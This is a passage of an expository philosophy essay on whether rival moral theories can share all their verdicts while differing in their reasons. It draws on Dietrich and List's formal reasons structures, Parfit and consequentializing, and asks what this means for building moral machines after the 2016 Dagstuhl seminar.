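# Whether moral theories are underdetermined by their verdicts, and whether a machine needs the reasons behind them

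## Moral verdicts, moral reasons and the question about machines

A moral theory is a systematic account of which acts are right or wrong and what makes them so. Two theories can agree about which acts are right and still disagree about why. Philosophers have discussed this possibility since at least the 1960s. It became a practical matter once engineers began to build machines that face moral choices, because such a machine might need only the right answers and not the reasons behind them.

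Suppose that Dana has promised to spend Saturday afternoon with Leo, a friend who is ill at home. On Saturday morning someone offers her a concert ticket. She would enjoy the concert, but Leo is lonely and has looked forward to the visit all week. Nearly everyone would agree that she ought to go to Leo. One person might say this is because the visit will do more good than the concert. Another might say it is because Dana gave her word, and that the good the visit will do is irrelevant. These two people share a *verdict*, a judgment that a particular act is permissible, required or wrong in a particular situation, but they differ over its *explanation*.

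The second person is probably closer to how most people think. W. D. Ross wrote in *What Makes Right Acts Right?* (1930) that when a "plain man" keeps a promise, he thinks "much more of the past than of the future", and usually only of the fact that he promised. But Ross is describing what people think, and people can reliably do the right thing without knowing what makes it right.

### Three families of moral theory

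Consequentialist theories hold that the rightness of an act depends, directly or indirectly, on the goodness of outcomes. The simplest, act-consequentialism, requires whichever act produces the most value overall. Classical utilitarianism is the version that counts only pleasure or welfare as valuable. For an act-consequentialist, Dana must visit Leo because nothing else she could do that afternoon would do as much good. Rule-consequentialism reaches the same verdict through rules. In Hooker's (2018) formulation, from *Moral Theory and its Role in Everyday Moral Thought and Action*, an act is obligatory if it falls under the code of rules that would have the best expected results if a high percentage of people internalised it. Such a code would surely contain a rule about promises.

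Kantian ethics, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, centres on respect for persons as beings who can reason and set their own goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) summarises Kant's supreme principle, the categorical imperative, as a requirement not to act in ways that fail to respect other people's rational nature. Leo arranged his week around Dana's promise. If she breaks it to go to a concert, she treats his reliance on her as something to use or discard as she likes.

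Contractualism ties wrongness to principles that people could justify to one another. In T. M. Scanlon's version, the best known, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that no one could reasonably reject. A principle that let people break promises whenever something more enjoyable came along would make promises nearly worthless to those who depend on them. Those people could reasonably reject it, so Dana may not act on it.

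Philosophers who write only about promises divide in a similar way. *Promising* (Scanlon, 1998) reports that many of them treat promising as a social practice and derive the duty to keep a promise from a duty to follow the practice's rules, either because the practice benefits society or because fairness demands it. Others hold that someone who breaks a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations they disappoint, whatever happens to the practice.

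All of these theories are meant to account for our considered judgments about cases and to explain those judgments, as Baumann describes in *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories*. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, use the term *deontic content* for all of a theory's verdicts without their explanation, and they represent both the verdicts and the reasons behind them mathematically.

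Agreement about Dana's Saturday is weak evidence of agreement in general. If the concert were instead a volunteer shift where she could do slightly more good than at Leo's bedside, even after counting his disappointment, act-consequentialism would seem to require her to break her promise, while a Kantian or a contractualist would probably still tell her to keep it. In *Consequentialism and Promises*, Liberman (2020) calls cases where breaking a promise would have better consequences a perennial worry about consequentialism. Such cases also support what Baumann calls the "Textbook View", that the families of theories disagree in both their verdicts and their explanations.

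A minority of philosophers reject the first half of that view. They argue that suitably refined versions of rival theories can match one another's verdicts in every case. If they are right, and the theories' explanations remain incompatible, then the correct verdicts *underdetermine* moral theory, meaning that they fit more than one theory and no further verdict would reveal which is true. Baumann distinguishes this from the more familiar complaint that moral theories are too general to settle concrete cases, since underdetermined theories may settle every case and still give the same verdicts.

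### Intermediate reasons and ultimate grounds

An explanation of a moral verdict can stop at different levels. In *The Structure of Normative Ethics*, Kagan (1992) imagines someone who can save a drowning person only by taking someone else's boat. The act would save a life, which counts in its favour, but it would also violate a property right, which counts against it. If the drowning person is the rescuer's wife, a special obligation may count as well. Kagan calls considerations like these normative factors. He distinguishes them from "foundational" theories, which purport to explain why these factors matter and others do not.

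An *intermediate reason* is an everyday consideration, such as that an act breaks a promise or causes pain. An *ultimate ground* is what fundamentally makes acts right under a moral theory, such as total welfare or principles that no one could reasonably reject. Kagan notes that two people may accept the same intermediate reasons but disagree about their ultimate ground, or agree on the ground but disagree about which reasons follow from it.

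Hooker shows how ordinary questioning leads from one level to the other. If someone asks why Dana should visit Leo when she could go to the concert, the answer is that she promised. If they ask why that matters, the answer is that morality requires people to keep their promises. When they ask why morality requires that, Hooker argues, whoever is answering must either admit to not knowing or turn to a moral theory, because a moral theory just is an ultimate answer to that question. Pluralists such as Ross would end the questioning earlier. They hold that a few duties, such as keeping promises and avoiding harm to the innocent, are fundamental and do not rest on any single principle.

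The status of intermediate reasons depends on the theory. For a contractualist or a rule-consequentialist, the full explanation of why it was wrong to break a promise still mentions a rule about promises. Hooker points out that for a traditional act-consequentialist, however, the fact that an act breaks a promise does not really count against it. On this theory, the act was wrong because it failed to maximise value, and the explanation is complete without mentioning the promise.

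Yet act-consequentialists do not usually want people to make decisions by calculating value. People often lack the information, gathering it takes time and effort, and they make mistakes. Hooker therefore expects better results from agents who routinely keep their promises and tell the truth, and most act-consequentialists agree. The standard that makes an act right is distinct from the procedure an agent should use to choose, and nearly every moral theory lets the two differ somewhat. A designer who was certain what ultimately makes acts right might therefore still have good reason to keep it out of a machine's deliberations.

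### The Dagstuhl seminar

From 29 May to 3 June 2016, twenty-six researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, for a seminar called "Engineering Moral Agents". They came from robotics, philosophy, law, security, political science and other fields. Some were pioneers of machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that respect moral norms. Winfield (2016), in *Engineering Moral Agents*, a blog post from the last day, describes the central aim as finding a way to formalise ethical rules so that they could be embedded in autonomous systems, understood by users and regulators, and verified and certified as correct.

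Winfield, a roboticist, had organised the week with the computer scientists Michael Fisher and Marija Slavkovik and the philosopher Christian List. The four published a short account of it the same year, *Engineering Moral Machines*, which compares two ways of building a machine that behaves morally.

In the constraint-based approach, designers identify a set of moral rules or principles and write them into the system, which then checks its possible actions against them. The standard example is Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which begin with a ban on harming humans. Such a ban gives no guidance to a machine that must choose between a grave harm to one person and lesser harms to several. Utilitarianism is comparatively easy to formalise because economists and decision theorists have already done much of the work. Common-sense morality is harder because its principles are vague,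 depend on context and conflict with one another, and Fisher and colleagues concede that nobody has completely formalised it. One large advantage of the approach is that when a system represents its moral reasoning in explicit symbols, engineers can in principle use formal verification to prove mathematically that the reasoning works as intended.

In the training approach, designers collect many moral decision problems, label each with the correct judgment, and use machine learning to produce a system that gives the correct judgment in new cases. Fisher and colleagues compare this to training a program to recognise cancer cells in medical images. The designers don't have to formalise a moral theory first, but someone has to supply the correct judgments, about which even moral philosophers disagree. Fisher and colleagues also expected training to be slow and error-prone, and warned that a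 system which learns its morality from data might be unable to explain why its actions are moral.

Machine-learning researchers were "severely under-represented" in the group that made that assessment, according to the organisers' summary in Schloss Dagstuhl's *Engineering Moral Agents* (2016). Training has since become the usual way to build general-purpose AI systems, and language models now produce explanations of their choices on request, though those explanations may not be accurate.

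The two approaches put different parts of a moral theory into the machine. A training set of problems and correct judgments supplies only verdicts. A rule such as "keep promises except in emergencies" supplies an intermediate reason but no ultimate ground, and a utilitarian and a contractualist could both accept it. The machine would contain the ultimate ground only if its designer formalised a whole theory, for instance by programming it to maximise expected welfare.

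The question about reasons arose in the seminar's discussion group on formalisation. The group recognised that competing moral theories can often account for the same recommendations, since a theory specifies both how we ought to act and why. Fisher and colleagues then ask whether a machine only needs to be right about how to act or must also be right about why, and they leave the question open.

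### What it could mean for a machine to need the why

Part of the difficulty is that the article uses "why" in several senses. When Fisher and colleagues pose the question, "why" refers to the ultimate ground, which is what divides rival moral theories. When they worry that a trained system could not explain its choices, an intermediate reason would often be enough, because a person who asks a machine why it did something seldom wants to hear about reasonable rejection.

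Suppose a care robot in a residential home tells Ruth, a resident, that it will come back at four o'clock to help her telephone her daughter. At ten to four Walter, who is bored, asks it to stay and play cards. The robot leaves and goes to Ruth. Assume that this was the right thing to do. Someone who insists that doing the right thing is not enough could be asking for any of four things.

*The designers must know the ultimate ground.* This demand applies to people, and the robot itself might simply follow a timetable. It matters in unusual cases. Suppose Ruth has dementia and by four o'clock has forgotten both the promise and her wish to make the call. If promises bind only because keeping them promotes welfare, the robot may as well stay with Walter. If they bind because of principles that no one in Ruth's position could reasonably reject, perhaps it must still go and offer. Designers who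 have not settled what makes promises binding cannot work out the answer from first principles, though they could still ask people to judge the case. But if two theories agree in every possible case, knowing which one is true would not change the robot's behaviour.

*The system must represent intermediate reasons.* The robot must represent the fact that it made Ruth a promise separately from the instruction to go to her room. It would meet this requirement if it registered both the promise and Walter's boredom and compared the two. Looking up each situation in a list of approved actions would not be enough, even if every entry were correct. The robot would not need to represent total welfare or reasonable rejection.

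*The system must act from those reasons.* A robot could keep an accurate record of its promises but go to Ruth because its charging point is in her room. A system's *operative reason* is the consideration that actually produces its choice, which here would be the charger. Moving the charger to Walter's room would reveal this if the robot then stayed with him for cards. A robot that acts from the promise would go to Ruth wherever the charger stood, and would treat staying with Walter as permissible if it had promised Ruth nothing.

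*The system must be able to state its reasons to others.* Walter asks the robot why it is leaving, and it replies that it promised to help Ruth at four. Walter and the manager of the home can then accept this reason or object to it. Fisher and colleagues remark that many people regard explaining one's actions as a crucial feature of moral agency. Kai Spiekermann, a political philosopher at the seminar, put the ability to justify choices ahead of a complete moral code.

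A system can meet some of these demands without meeting others. To act from a reason, it must represent that reason in some form, but it can also represent a reason that has no effect on what it does. Stating a reason guarantees even less, because the robot's reply to Walter might come from separate software that composes plausible answers without any access to what caused the robot to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Nomy Arpaly the view that a morally good agent responds to the right reasons even if she cannot articulate them. People can also learn a machine's operative reasons without the machine stating them. The seminar's participants wanted some systems, including driverless cars, to carry "ethical black boxes" that record the internal process behind a moral decision so that investigators can examine it after an accident.

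## How one set of verdicts can rest on different sets of reasons

In *What Matters and How it Matters*, Dietrich and List ask how much we can learn about a theory's reasons from its verdicts alone. They conclude that the same verdicts often fit several sets of reasons, although some verdicts rule out whole types of theory. Participants in the Dagstuhl seminar heard an early version of the paper.

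The framework began as a theory of ordinary choice. Dietrich and List (2009) proposed that a person's preferences depend on the reasons that motivate that person and on a "weighing relation" between combinations of those reasons. In *Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (2016), they used the idea to explain why people's choices change with the framing of a problem or with local social norms. The moral version keeps most of the mathematics but replaces the properties that motivate a person with those that make acts right according to a moral theory.

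### Verdicts as a function

A *context* is a situation in which someone has to choose, and the *options* are the things they can choose from. The description of a context can include anything that bears on the choice, such as local customs, earlier events and who is choosing. Dietrich and List advise against including these details in the options. Leaving them out allows the same option to appear in more than one context, so we can ask whether an option that is permissible in one context is also permissible in another.

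A *rightness function*, R, assigns to each context K the set R(K) of options that are permissible in K. On Dana's Saturday the options are the visit and the concert, and R(K) contains only the visit. If she were free to do either, R(K) would contain both. In a moral dilemma where every available act is wrong, R(K) is empty. R contains no information about why an option is permissible.

The obvious way to explain a rightness function is to rank all the options from best to worst, so that the permissible options in any context are the highest-ranked ones available. Dietrich and List object that a ranking explains little, since someone who learns that the visit is better than the concert can still ask what makes it better. They also object that some sensible verdicts fit no ranking.

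### Sen's slices of cake

Their example of such verdicts comes from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest at a dinner party may choose any slice of cake except the biggest, because taking the biggest would be greedy. When the host offers a big, a medium and a small slice, the guest may take the medium or the small one. When the host offers only the medium and small slices, the medium is the biggest, so the guest must take the small one.

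Suppose some ranking produced these verdicts. The medium slice is permissible when all three are on offer, so it must rank at least as high as the small one. It would therefore also be permissible when only those two are on offer. The verdicts forbid this, so no ranking produces them.

An observer who saw only the guest's choices might call them inconsistent. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that no one can tell whether a pattern of choice is consistent without referring to something outside it, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

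Neumann (2007), in *Choosing and Describing*, replies that such examples count against rankings only because the descriptions of the options leave out features crucial to the choice. If "medium slice, the biggest on offer" and "medium slice, with a bigger one beside it" are different options, a ranking can put them in different places. Dietrich and List agree that redescription can always rescue a ranking. In the extreme case, one describes every option so fully that it occurs in only one context, then ranks the permissible options in each context above the impermissible ones, but such a ranking only restates the verdicts. Dietrich and List prefer to keep the original description of the slice and treat its being the biggest on offer as a relation between the slice and the context.

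### Properties and how they weigh

In the framework, a *property* is a feature that an option has in a context. Properties come in three kinds, which Dietrich and List illustrate with a restaurant menu:

- An *option property* depends only on the option. A vegetarian dish is vegetarian on any menu.
- A *context property* depends only on the context. That a menu offers two or more dishes is true or false whichever dish one considers.
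- A *relational property* depends on both. The same dish can be the most calorific on one menu and not on another.

A *reasons structure* consists of a relevance function and a weighing relation. The relevance function, N, assigns to each context K the set N(K) of properties that matter morally there. The weighing relation, ⊵, compares sets of properties, and "S ⊵ S′" means that S outweighs or ties with S′. The only constraint is that if two contexts have the same context properties, the same properties must matter in both, so that any difference in what matters can be attributed to a difference between the contexts.

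To get a verdict on an option x in context K, one lists all of x's properties in that context and crosses out those that do not matter there. Call what is left N(x,K). One does the same for every other available option and compares the results. An option is permissible if its set of relevant properties outweighs or ties with the set of every available option:

R(K) = {x available in K : N(x,K) ⊵ N(y,K) for every y available in K}

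For a utilitarian, the relevant properties always have the form "the total welfare is x", and a set containing "the total welfare is 15" outweighs one containing "the total welfare is 10". A theory of rights might instead treat each rights violation as a relevant property and let smaller sets outweigh larger ones, so that the agent must violate as few rights as possible. In a stricter theory, only the empty set outweighs anything. When every option violates some right, the minimising theory permits the one with the fewest violations, while the strict theory permits nothing.

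In the cake example, call a choice *polite* if it is not the biggest slice on offer, and let this be the only property that matters in any context. The set containing *polite* outweighs the empty set, and each set ties with itself. When there are three slices, the medium and small ones are polite, so both are permissible. When only those two are on offer, the medium slice loses this relational property, though the slice itself is unchanged, and the guest must take the small one.

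### Two parents and three explanations

The cake example shows that verdicts can have a reasons structure even when no ranking fits them. Another of Dietrich and List's examples shows that the same verdicts can have more than one reasons structure.

Alf is the parent of Alfie, and Bert is the parent of Bertie. According to one moral theory, parents should promote the welfare of all children but count their own child's welfare double. Suppose one option gives Alfie a welfare of 3 and Bertie a welfare of 1, written (3, 1), and the other option is (1, 4). Under this theory, the options score as follows.

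| Who is choosing | Score of (3, 1) | Score of (1, 4) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alf | 2×3 + 1 = 7 | 2×1 + 4 = 6 | Alf must choose (3, 1) |
| Bert | 3 + 2×1 = 5 | 1 + 2×4 = 9 | Bert must choose (1, 4) |

Dietrich and List give three reasons structures that produce these verdicts, and the same verdicts for any other pair of welfare levels.

*The weights depend on the parent.* Only the children's welfare levels matter, whoever is choosing, but each parent has a different weighing relation. When Alf chooses, Alfie's welfare counts double, so the set {Alfie has 3, Bertie has 1} outweighs {Alfie has 1, Bertie has 4} by 7 to 6. When Bert chooses, Bertie's welfare counts double, so the second set outweighs the first by 9 to 5. This needs a slightly more general definition of a reasons structure, since the basic one has a single weighing relation for all contexts.

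*The parent's identity is a relevant property.* The same weighing relation applies to both parents, but the sets it compares also contain "the agent is Alf" or "the agent is Bert". The relation ranks {Alfie has 3, Bertie has 1, the agent is Alf} above {Alfie has 1, Bertie has 4, the agent is Alf}. When "the agent is Bert" replaces "the agent is Alf" in both sets, the ranking is reversed.

*What matters is whose child it is.* The relevant properties are the welfare of the agent's own child and the welfare of the other child. The same formula, twice the first plus the second, applies to both parents. Option (3, 1) gives Alf's child 3 and Bert's child 1, so it scores 7 for Alf (2 × 3 + 1) and 5 for Bert (2 × 1 + 3).

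The three structures do not all belong to the same family of theories. Dietrich and List classify the one in which the weights depend on the parent as consequentialist, because only the welfare levels that the options produce are relevant. They classify the other two as non-consequentialist, because those also count facts about the agent. None of the three relies on strange or contrived properties. Dietrich and List call this phenomenon the "underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content" and liken it to W. V. Quine's thesis that one body of observations can fit several scientific theories.

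The match holds only over the contexts in the model, where Alf is always Alfie's parent. Suppose that Alf and Bert each adopted the other's child. If what matters is whose child it is, Alf should now count Bertie's welfare double. The two structures that mention Alf by name would still have him favour Alfie until someone revised them. A defender of those structures would revise them, and the match would return. But two theories that agree in every case anyone has considered may still disagree in a new one. Such agreement is therefore weaker than deontic equivalence, which requires agreement in every case.

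### Which verdicts have a reasons structure

Some sets of verdicts have no reasons structure, given the properties that a theorist is willing to consider. Suppose that the only properties of a slice of cake are its size in grams and its flavour. Adding a bigger slice doesn't change the properties of the medium slice or the small one, so no structure built from those properties could permit the medium slice in one context and forbid it in the other.

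Dietrich and List's representation theorem turns this observation into a general test. A set of properties S is *sometimes choice-worthy* in the presence of S′ if, in at least one context, an option with exactly the properties in S is right while an option with exactly the properties in S′ is available. Under their Axiom 2, an option available in a context is right there if its set of properties is sometimes choice-worthy in the presence of the set belonging to each option available in that context. By the theorem, a rightness function has a reasons structure if and only if it satisfies this axiom.

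Roughly, the axiom requires that like cases be treated alike. If a kind of option has been acceptable alongside each kind of option now available, it must be acceptable here too, even if it has never been acceptable alongside all of them at once.

The argument for the theorem starts with a rightness function that satisfies the axiom. We can then build a reasons structure in which every property under consideration matters in every context, and in which S outweighs or ties with S′ whenever S is sometimes choice-worthy in the presence of S′. Every option that the function permits passes the structure's test, because its properties are choice-worthy in the context where it is permitted, and the definition requires only one such context. Conversely, the axiom requires the function to permit every option that passes the test. So the structure and the function permit the same options.

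For the other direction, suppose some reasons structure produces the verdicts. If two options in one context have exactly the same properties as two options in another, the contexts also share their context properties, so the same things matter in both. The structure must then compare the two pairs in the same way, as the axiom requires.

### What verdicts reveal about a theory

Although verdicts do not completely settle the reasons behind them, they might still reveal something about those reasons. Dietrich and List take six attributes by which philosophers classify moral theories and define each in terms of reasons structures. For each attribute, they ask whether every rightness function that has a reasons structure also has one with that attribute. If so, nobody could tell from the verdicts that a theory lacks the attribute. If not, some sets of verdicts rule it out.

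| Attribute | A theory has it if | Does every set of verdicts allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | only option properties ever matter | No |
| Universalist | the same properties matter in every context | Yes |
| Agent-neutral, as to what is on the list | the list of properties that matter is the same for every agent | Yes |
| Agent-neutral, as to the properties themselves | no property that matters depends on who the agent is | No |
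| Monistic | each option has exactly one relevant property in each context | No, with ordinary properties |
| Teleological | the weighing relation behaves like "at least as good as" | No, but exceptions may be rare |
| Atomistic | adding the same properties to both sides never changes a comparison | No, with ordinary properties |

The cake example is not consequentialist, because whether taking a slice is polite depends on what else is on offer. Some philosophers who try to rewrite every moral theory in consequentialist form use a broader definition, under which facts about the agent may also count as consequences. Dietrich and List reply that the cake example would still not fit, because politeness here depends on the available options and not on the agent.

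Dietrich and List mention another way out in a footnote. A theory could hold that being the big slice counts against a slice whenever the big slice is on offer, and that being the medium slice counts against it whenever the big one is absent. Both are option properties, and the theory gives the right verdicts. Dietrich and List regard such moves as contrived and assume that the available properties are not rich enough to allow them. So the "no" holds only if the list of relevant properties must stay the same from one table to the next.

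Every moral theory has a universalist counterpart that reaches the same verdicts while treating the same properties as relevant in every context. Suppose one theory holds that wearing shoes indoors matters morally in some countries and not in others. Another holds that the only thing that matters, in every country, is whether a guest follows the customs of the house. The two theories can agree about every visit to every home. The proof of the representation theorem shows why there is always such a counterpart, since it constructs one. However, some of the counterpart's properties may be relational. "Follows the customs of the house" depends on the house, so the universalist version may not be consequentialist even if the original was.

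Philosophers define "agent-neutral" in more than one way, and whether a theory counts as agent-neutral depends on the definition. Ethical egoism, the view that people should pursue their own interests, can be stated in different ways. One version has a different list of what matters for each person, with Alf's welfare on Alf's list and Bert's on Bert's. Another has a single list for everybody, containing "the agent's own welfare", but whose welfare that is still depends on the agent.

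That dependence on who is choosing is harder to remove. In Bernard Williams's example, an army captain is about to kill ten innocent people and offers to spare nine of them if Jim, a passer-by, will kill one. A theory that forbids killing but treats letting die differently requires Jim to refuse. The captain then kills all ten, which the same theory forbids him to do. So the same outcome is permissible for Jim to choose but wrong for the captain to choose. To explain this, the theory needs a property such as "involves a killing by the person choosing".

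**Monistic and atomistic.** Dietrich and List adapt an example from Larry Temkin. An agent can cure one young person of a terminal illness, save ten thousand people from a considerable impairment, or save several billion people from a very slight one. Suppose the total welfare from these options is 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 respectively. Many people would choose the ten thousand over the one, and the billions over the ten thousand, because this does more good. But they would choose the one over the billions, because letting someone die to spare others a very slight impairment seems disrespectful, however many others there are. Total welfare cannot explain all three judgments, so the theory needs disrespect as a second relevant property.

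Atomism fails for a related reason. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy points out that an act's illegality is usually a reason against it but can be a reason in favour, for instance when someone breaks a law to protest its intrusion on private life. If illegality can count for or against an act depending on the act's other features, no fixed weight for it will give the right verdicts.

A theory can become both monistic and atomistic if theorists may combine properties freely. For example, "produces 15,000 units of welfare and is disrespectful" can count as one property. If theorists combine all of each option's relevant properties this way, each option has exactly one relevant property, so the theory is monistic. It is also atomistic, because no separate properties are left to combine.

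**Teleological.** A relation that means "at least as good as" should be *transitive*: if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. It should also be *reflexive*: everything is at least as good as itself. Dietrich and List show that the circular preferences in Temkin's example need not violate transitivity. Sparing the billions is disrespectful only when the one dying person could have been cured instead, so that option has different relevant properties in different choices. They rank every set of properties that includes disrespect below every set that does not, and rank the sets within each group by total welfare. This ranking contains no circle, and it selects the ten thousand when all three options are available.

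Other verdicts do require an intransitive relation. In Dietrich and List's abstract example, there are three options, x, y and z, where y is wrong whenever x is available and everything else is permissible. Suppose a donor can buy a clinic ten incubators (x), buy it nine for the same money (y), or buy a school a library (z). Buying nine incubators is wrong if ten are possible, but the library is always permissible and never required. If permissible options must tie, the library ties with both ten incubators and nine, even though ten are better than nine.

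An easier explanation is that libraries and incubators are too different to compare. It requires a different rule for deriving verdicts, under which an option is permissible if no available option outweighs it. Dietrich and List discuss this rule for incomparable cases in an appendix. Under this rule, the donor's verdicts no longer require an intransitive relation, only that ten incubators outweigh nine. So whether these verdicts rule out a teleological theory depends partly on how the theory derives permissions from weights.

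Dietrich and List are unsure whether many plausible theories need an intransitive relation. Satisficing utilitarianism, which permits any option with at least 0.8 times the total welfare of every alternative, could use one. They instead represent it with a relational property, "at least 0.8 times as good as every alternative", and say the theory needs a property of this sort. That claim seems too strong on their own definitions, because one could keep total welfare as the only relevant property and let one level outweigh or tie with another whenever it is at least 0.8 times as large. Then 70 ties with 85, and 85 ties with 100, but 70 loses to 100. This relation is intransitive, but it gives the same verdicts using only option properties. The verdicts of satisficing utilitarianism therefore do not determine whether it is consequentialist or teleological.

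Reflexivity fails only for certain dilemmas. For example, if murder is wrong even when it is the only option available, its relevant properties cannot rank equally with themselves.

### The problem of artificial properties

Most of these results depend on which properties a theorist admits as candidates for moral relevance. Sensible verdicts such as those about the cake have no reasons structure if the theorist admits too few properties, but admitting too many gives every set of verdicts a reasons structure, however absurd the verdicts are.

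Suppose a rule requires people to lie on even dates and tell the truth on odd ones. For each option x and each context K, we can define the property of *being option x in context K*, which only one option in one context can have. Let "being x in K" outweigh or tie with "being y in K" whenever the rule permits x in K and y is available there. The formula for R then returns exactly the rule's verdicts. The construction doesn't depend on dates or lying, so it would work for any other rule. Axiom 2 holds automatically because options in different contexts never have the same properties, so the verdict in one context has no bearing on the verdict in another.

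Dietrich and List accept that a structure like this explains nothing. They say that we need at least a provisional view about which properties could make an act right before we can usefully ask whether verdicts have a reasons structure. They suggest that the admissible properties might be those that are natural, simple or salient to human beings, but they do not defend any of these criteria or work out which properties each would admit.

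People who disagree about ethics may well disagree about where to draw the line between one moral consideration and another. In an example adapted from Temkin, Dietrich and List define an option as disrespectful when someone loses far more from it, compared with some alternative, than anyone would lose from the alternative. A pluralist will treat disrespect as a moral consideration separate from welfare. A monist could answer that the definition mentions only gains and losses of welfare, so disrespect is just a more complicated fact about welfare. The verdicts count as evidence for pluralism only once this answer has been refuted.

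A theorist who excluded all artificial properties would still have to choose between structures. The example of Alf and Bert uses only welfare levels and the identity of the parents, and the donor example uses only incubators and a library. Artificial properties do make the number of possible structures much larger.

### Do the structures capture reasons?

In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that the properties in such a structure are always reasons, or that they include all reasons. The paper mainly discusses the theory of ordinary choice, but its objections also apply to moral theories. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea because of the taste, and the coffee always comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A structure that lists the colour of the cup as the only relevant property predicts every choice correctly, but the colour is not the person's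 reason. Excluding artificial properties such as "being option x in context K" would not help, because the colour of a cup is a natural property.

According to Schwarz, Dietrich and List give no informative account of what makes a property relevant. They could stipulate that the relevant properties are the ones that are reasons, but then they could not use relevant properties to explain what reasons are. This matters little when the framework is used to write down a theory whose defenders have already stated their reasons, but it is a serious obstacle for anyone trying to recover reasons from verdicts.

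The other objection concerns reasons that the structure omits. Rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella, but the person ultimately cares about staying warm and dry, and a full description of the alternatives would list those properties and leave out the rain. Schwarz concludes that Dietrich and List model what ultimately matters to someone and not the many facts that bear on how to achieve it. Similarly, a utilitarian reasons structure contains total welfare but not the fact that a patient has an infection, though a doctor would give that as the reason for prescribing an antibiotic.

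The framework also does not specify how deep an explanation should go. Ross could list "keeps a promise" and "prevents harm" as relevant properties and give each a certain weight. A contractualist could adopt the same list and weights, and add that they hold because no one could reasonably reject principles that incorporate them. The two would then share a reasons structure but disagree about its ultimate ground.

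In *Going Algorithmic*, a chapter of his book on underdetermination, Baumann (2025) credits Dietrich and List with showing how theories can differ while their verdicts agree, but observes that they say relatively little about why the explanations in different reasons structures are incompatible. This matters because different structures may express the same explanation. If someone asks Alf why he chose (3, 1), he can answer that Alfie is his child and that parents should count their own children double. All three structures fit this answer, and Alf might reasonably regard them as three ways of writing it down. In the donor's case, by contrast, either the library is exactly as good as ten incubators or the two cannot be compared, and no one can consistently believe both.

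## Rewriting theories, and Parfit's claim that they converge

Dietrich and List use small models to show that different reasons can lead to the same verdicts. Two bodies of work suggest that the theories philosophers actually defend can also match one another's verdicts. One uses a technique called *consequentializing*, which rewrites a non-consequentialist theory as an instruction to bring about the best outcome. The other is Derek Parfit's argument in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best forms of Kantian ethics, contractualism and rule-consequentialism lead to the same principles.

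### The recipe for consequentializing

Bernard Williams's story of Jim and the captain is a standard objection to consequentialism. If Jim shoots one of twenty captives, the other nineteen go free, and if he refuses, the captain shoots them all. A utilitarian will say Jim must shoot, while a theory that forbids killing an innocent person even to prevent more killings requires him to refuse.

In 1993, James Dreier described a recipe for matching such a theory. We first count the features that make acts wrong according to the theory as bad features of outcomes. If the theory forbids breaking promises, for example, then the fact that someone broke a promise is a bad feature of the outcome. We then rank outcomes so that, in every choice, the acts the theory permits have the best ones. An agent who always brings about the best outcome will then do only what the theory permits.

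The recipe needs a broad notion of an outcome, because people ordinarily think of a killing as an act and only the death as its consequence. *Going Algorithmic* describes an early attempt by Oldenquist, who in 1966 divided acts into ever smaller events, so that lying became a consequence of speaking in a certain way. Critics objected that cheating in an exam consists of writing notes on a card and looking at them, and is not a further event that these actions cause. Later consequentializers dropped the causal requirement and included in an act's outcome everything that would be true if the agent performed it. If Jim shot a captive, it would be true that Jim had killed someone, so that fact is part of the outcome.

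### Why the ranking must depend on the agent

Counting killings as bad does not yet give the right verdict. If Jim shoots, the outcome contains one killing, and if he refuses, it contains ten. However bad a killing is, ten are worse than one, so Jim still ought to shoot.

A theorist could rank a killing by Jim as worse than ten killings by the captain. But if this ranking holds for everyone, it holds for the captain too. Suppose Jim has agreed to shoot, and the captain can now stop him only by shooting all ten captives. The ranking implies that the captain should shoot them, which no opponent of killing wants to conclude.

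The usual solution is to give each agent a separate ranking. Suppose that for every agent, a killing by someone else counts as −1 and a killing by that agent counts as −100.

| Outcome | Value relative to Jim | Value relative to the captain |
|---|---|---|
| Jim shoots one captive | −100 | −1 |
| The captain shoots ten captives | −10 | −1,000 |

Now Jim must refuse, and the captain must not shoot the ten to stop him. Under the same scoring, Jim would have to shoot if there were 101 captives, because refusing would score −101. That suits a theory that prohibits killing unless enough lives are at stake, but an absolute prohibition needs something stronger. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. Andrew Schroeder (2017) represents a ban on lying by having each agent assign infinite disvalue to their own lies. Dreier's version compares outcomes by the forbidden act first and considers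 everything else only to break ties.

The ranking may also have to depend on the time. Suppose Jim could avoid killing five people next week only by killing one today. On the numbers above, killing today ranks higher, at −100 compared with −500, but theories that forbid killing to prevent other people's killings typically forbid this too.

Common-sense morality also gives people some freedom to do less good than they could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* gives the example of someone in moderate pain who has two tablets and needs both because of a tolerance to the drug. Two strangers in similar pain need only one tablet each. Intuitively, the owner may keep the tablets or give them away. To get this result, Douglas Portmore uses two rankings, one by other people's welfare and one by everyone's welfare with the agent's own multiplied by ten. An act is permissible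 unless some alternative beats it on both. If relieving one person's pain is worth 1, keeping the tablets scores 0 and 10, while giving them away scores 2 and 2, so both acts are permissible. *Consequentializing* concedes that the multiplier of ten seems arbitrary.

Portmore's Deontic Equivalence Thesis holds that such methods can give every remotely plausible non-consequentialist theory a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts. Dreier's Extensional Equivalence Thesis is nearly the same, holding that every plausible moral view has a consequentialist equivalent that agrees with it about every act. Each rival theory gets its own counterpart, and neither philosopher claims that a single consequentialist theory matches all the others. The word "plausible" also lets defenders of the thesis set aside some theories they cannot match.

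### Brown's limits

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some familiar theories have no consequentialist counterpart. In Brown's formal model, an agent i chooses from a finite set A of possible worlds, and R_i(A) is the set of worlds that the agent may choose. This is a rightness function with the agent written separately. A theory is consequentialist if exactly one complete ranking of worlds, shared by all agents, puts the permissible worlds at the top in every choice. Brown proves that a theory passes this test if and only if it meets three conditions:

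- *Agent neutrality.* R_i(A) = R_j(A) for any two agents i and j. What is permissible depends on the available worlds and not on who is choosing.
- *No moral dilemmas.* R_i(A) is never empty. Something is always permissible.
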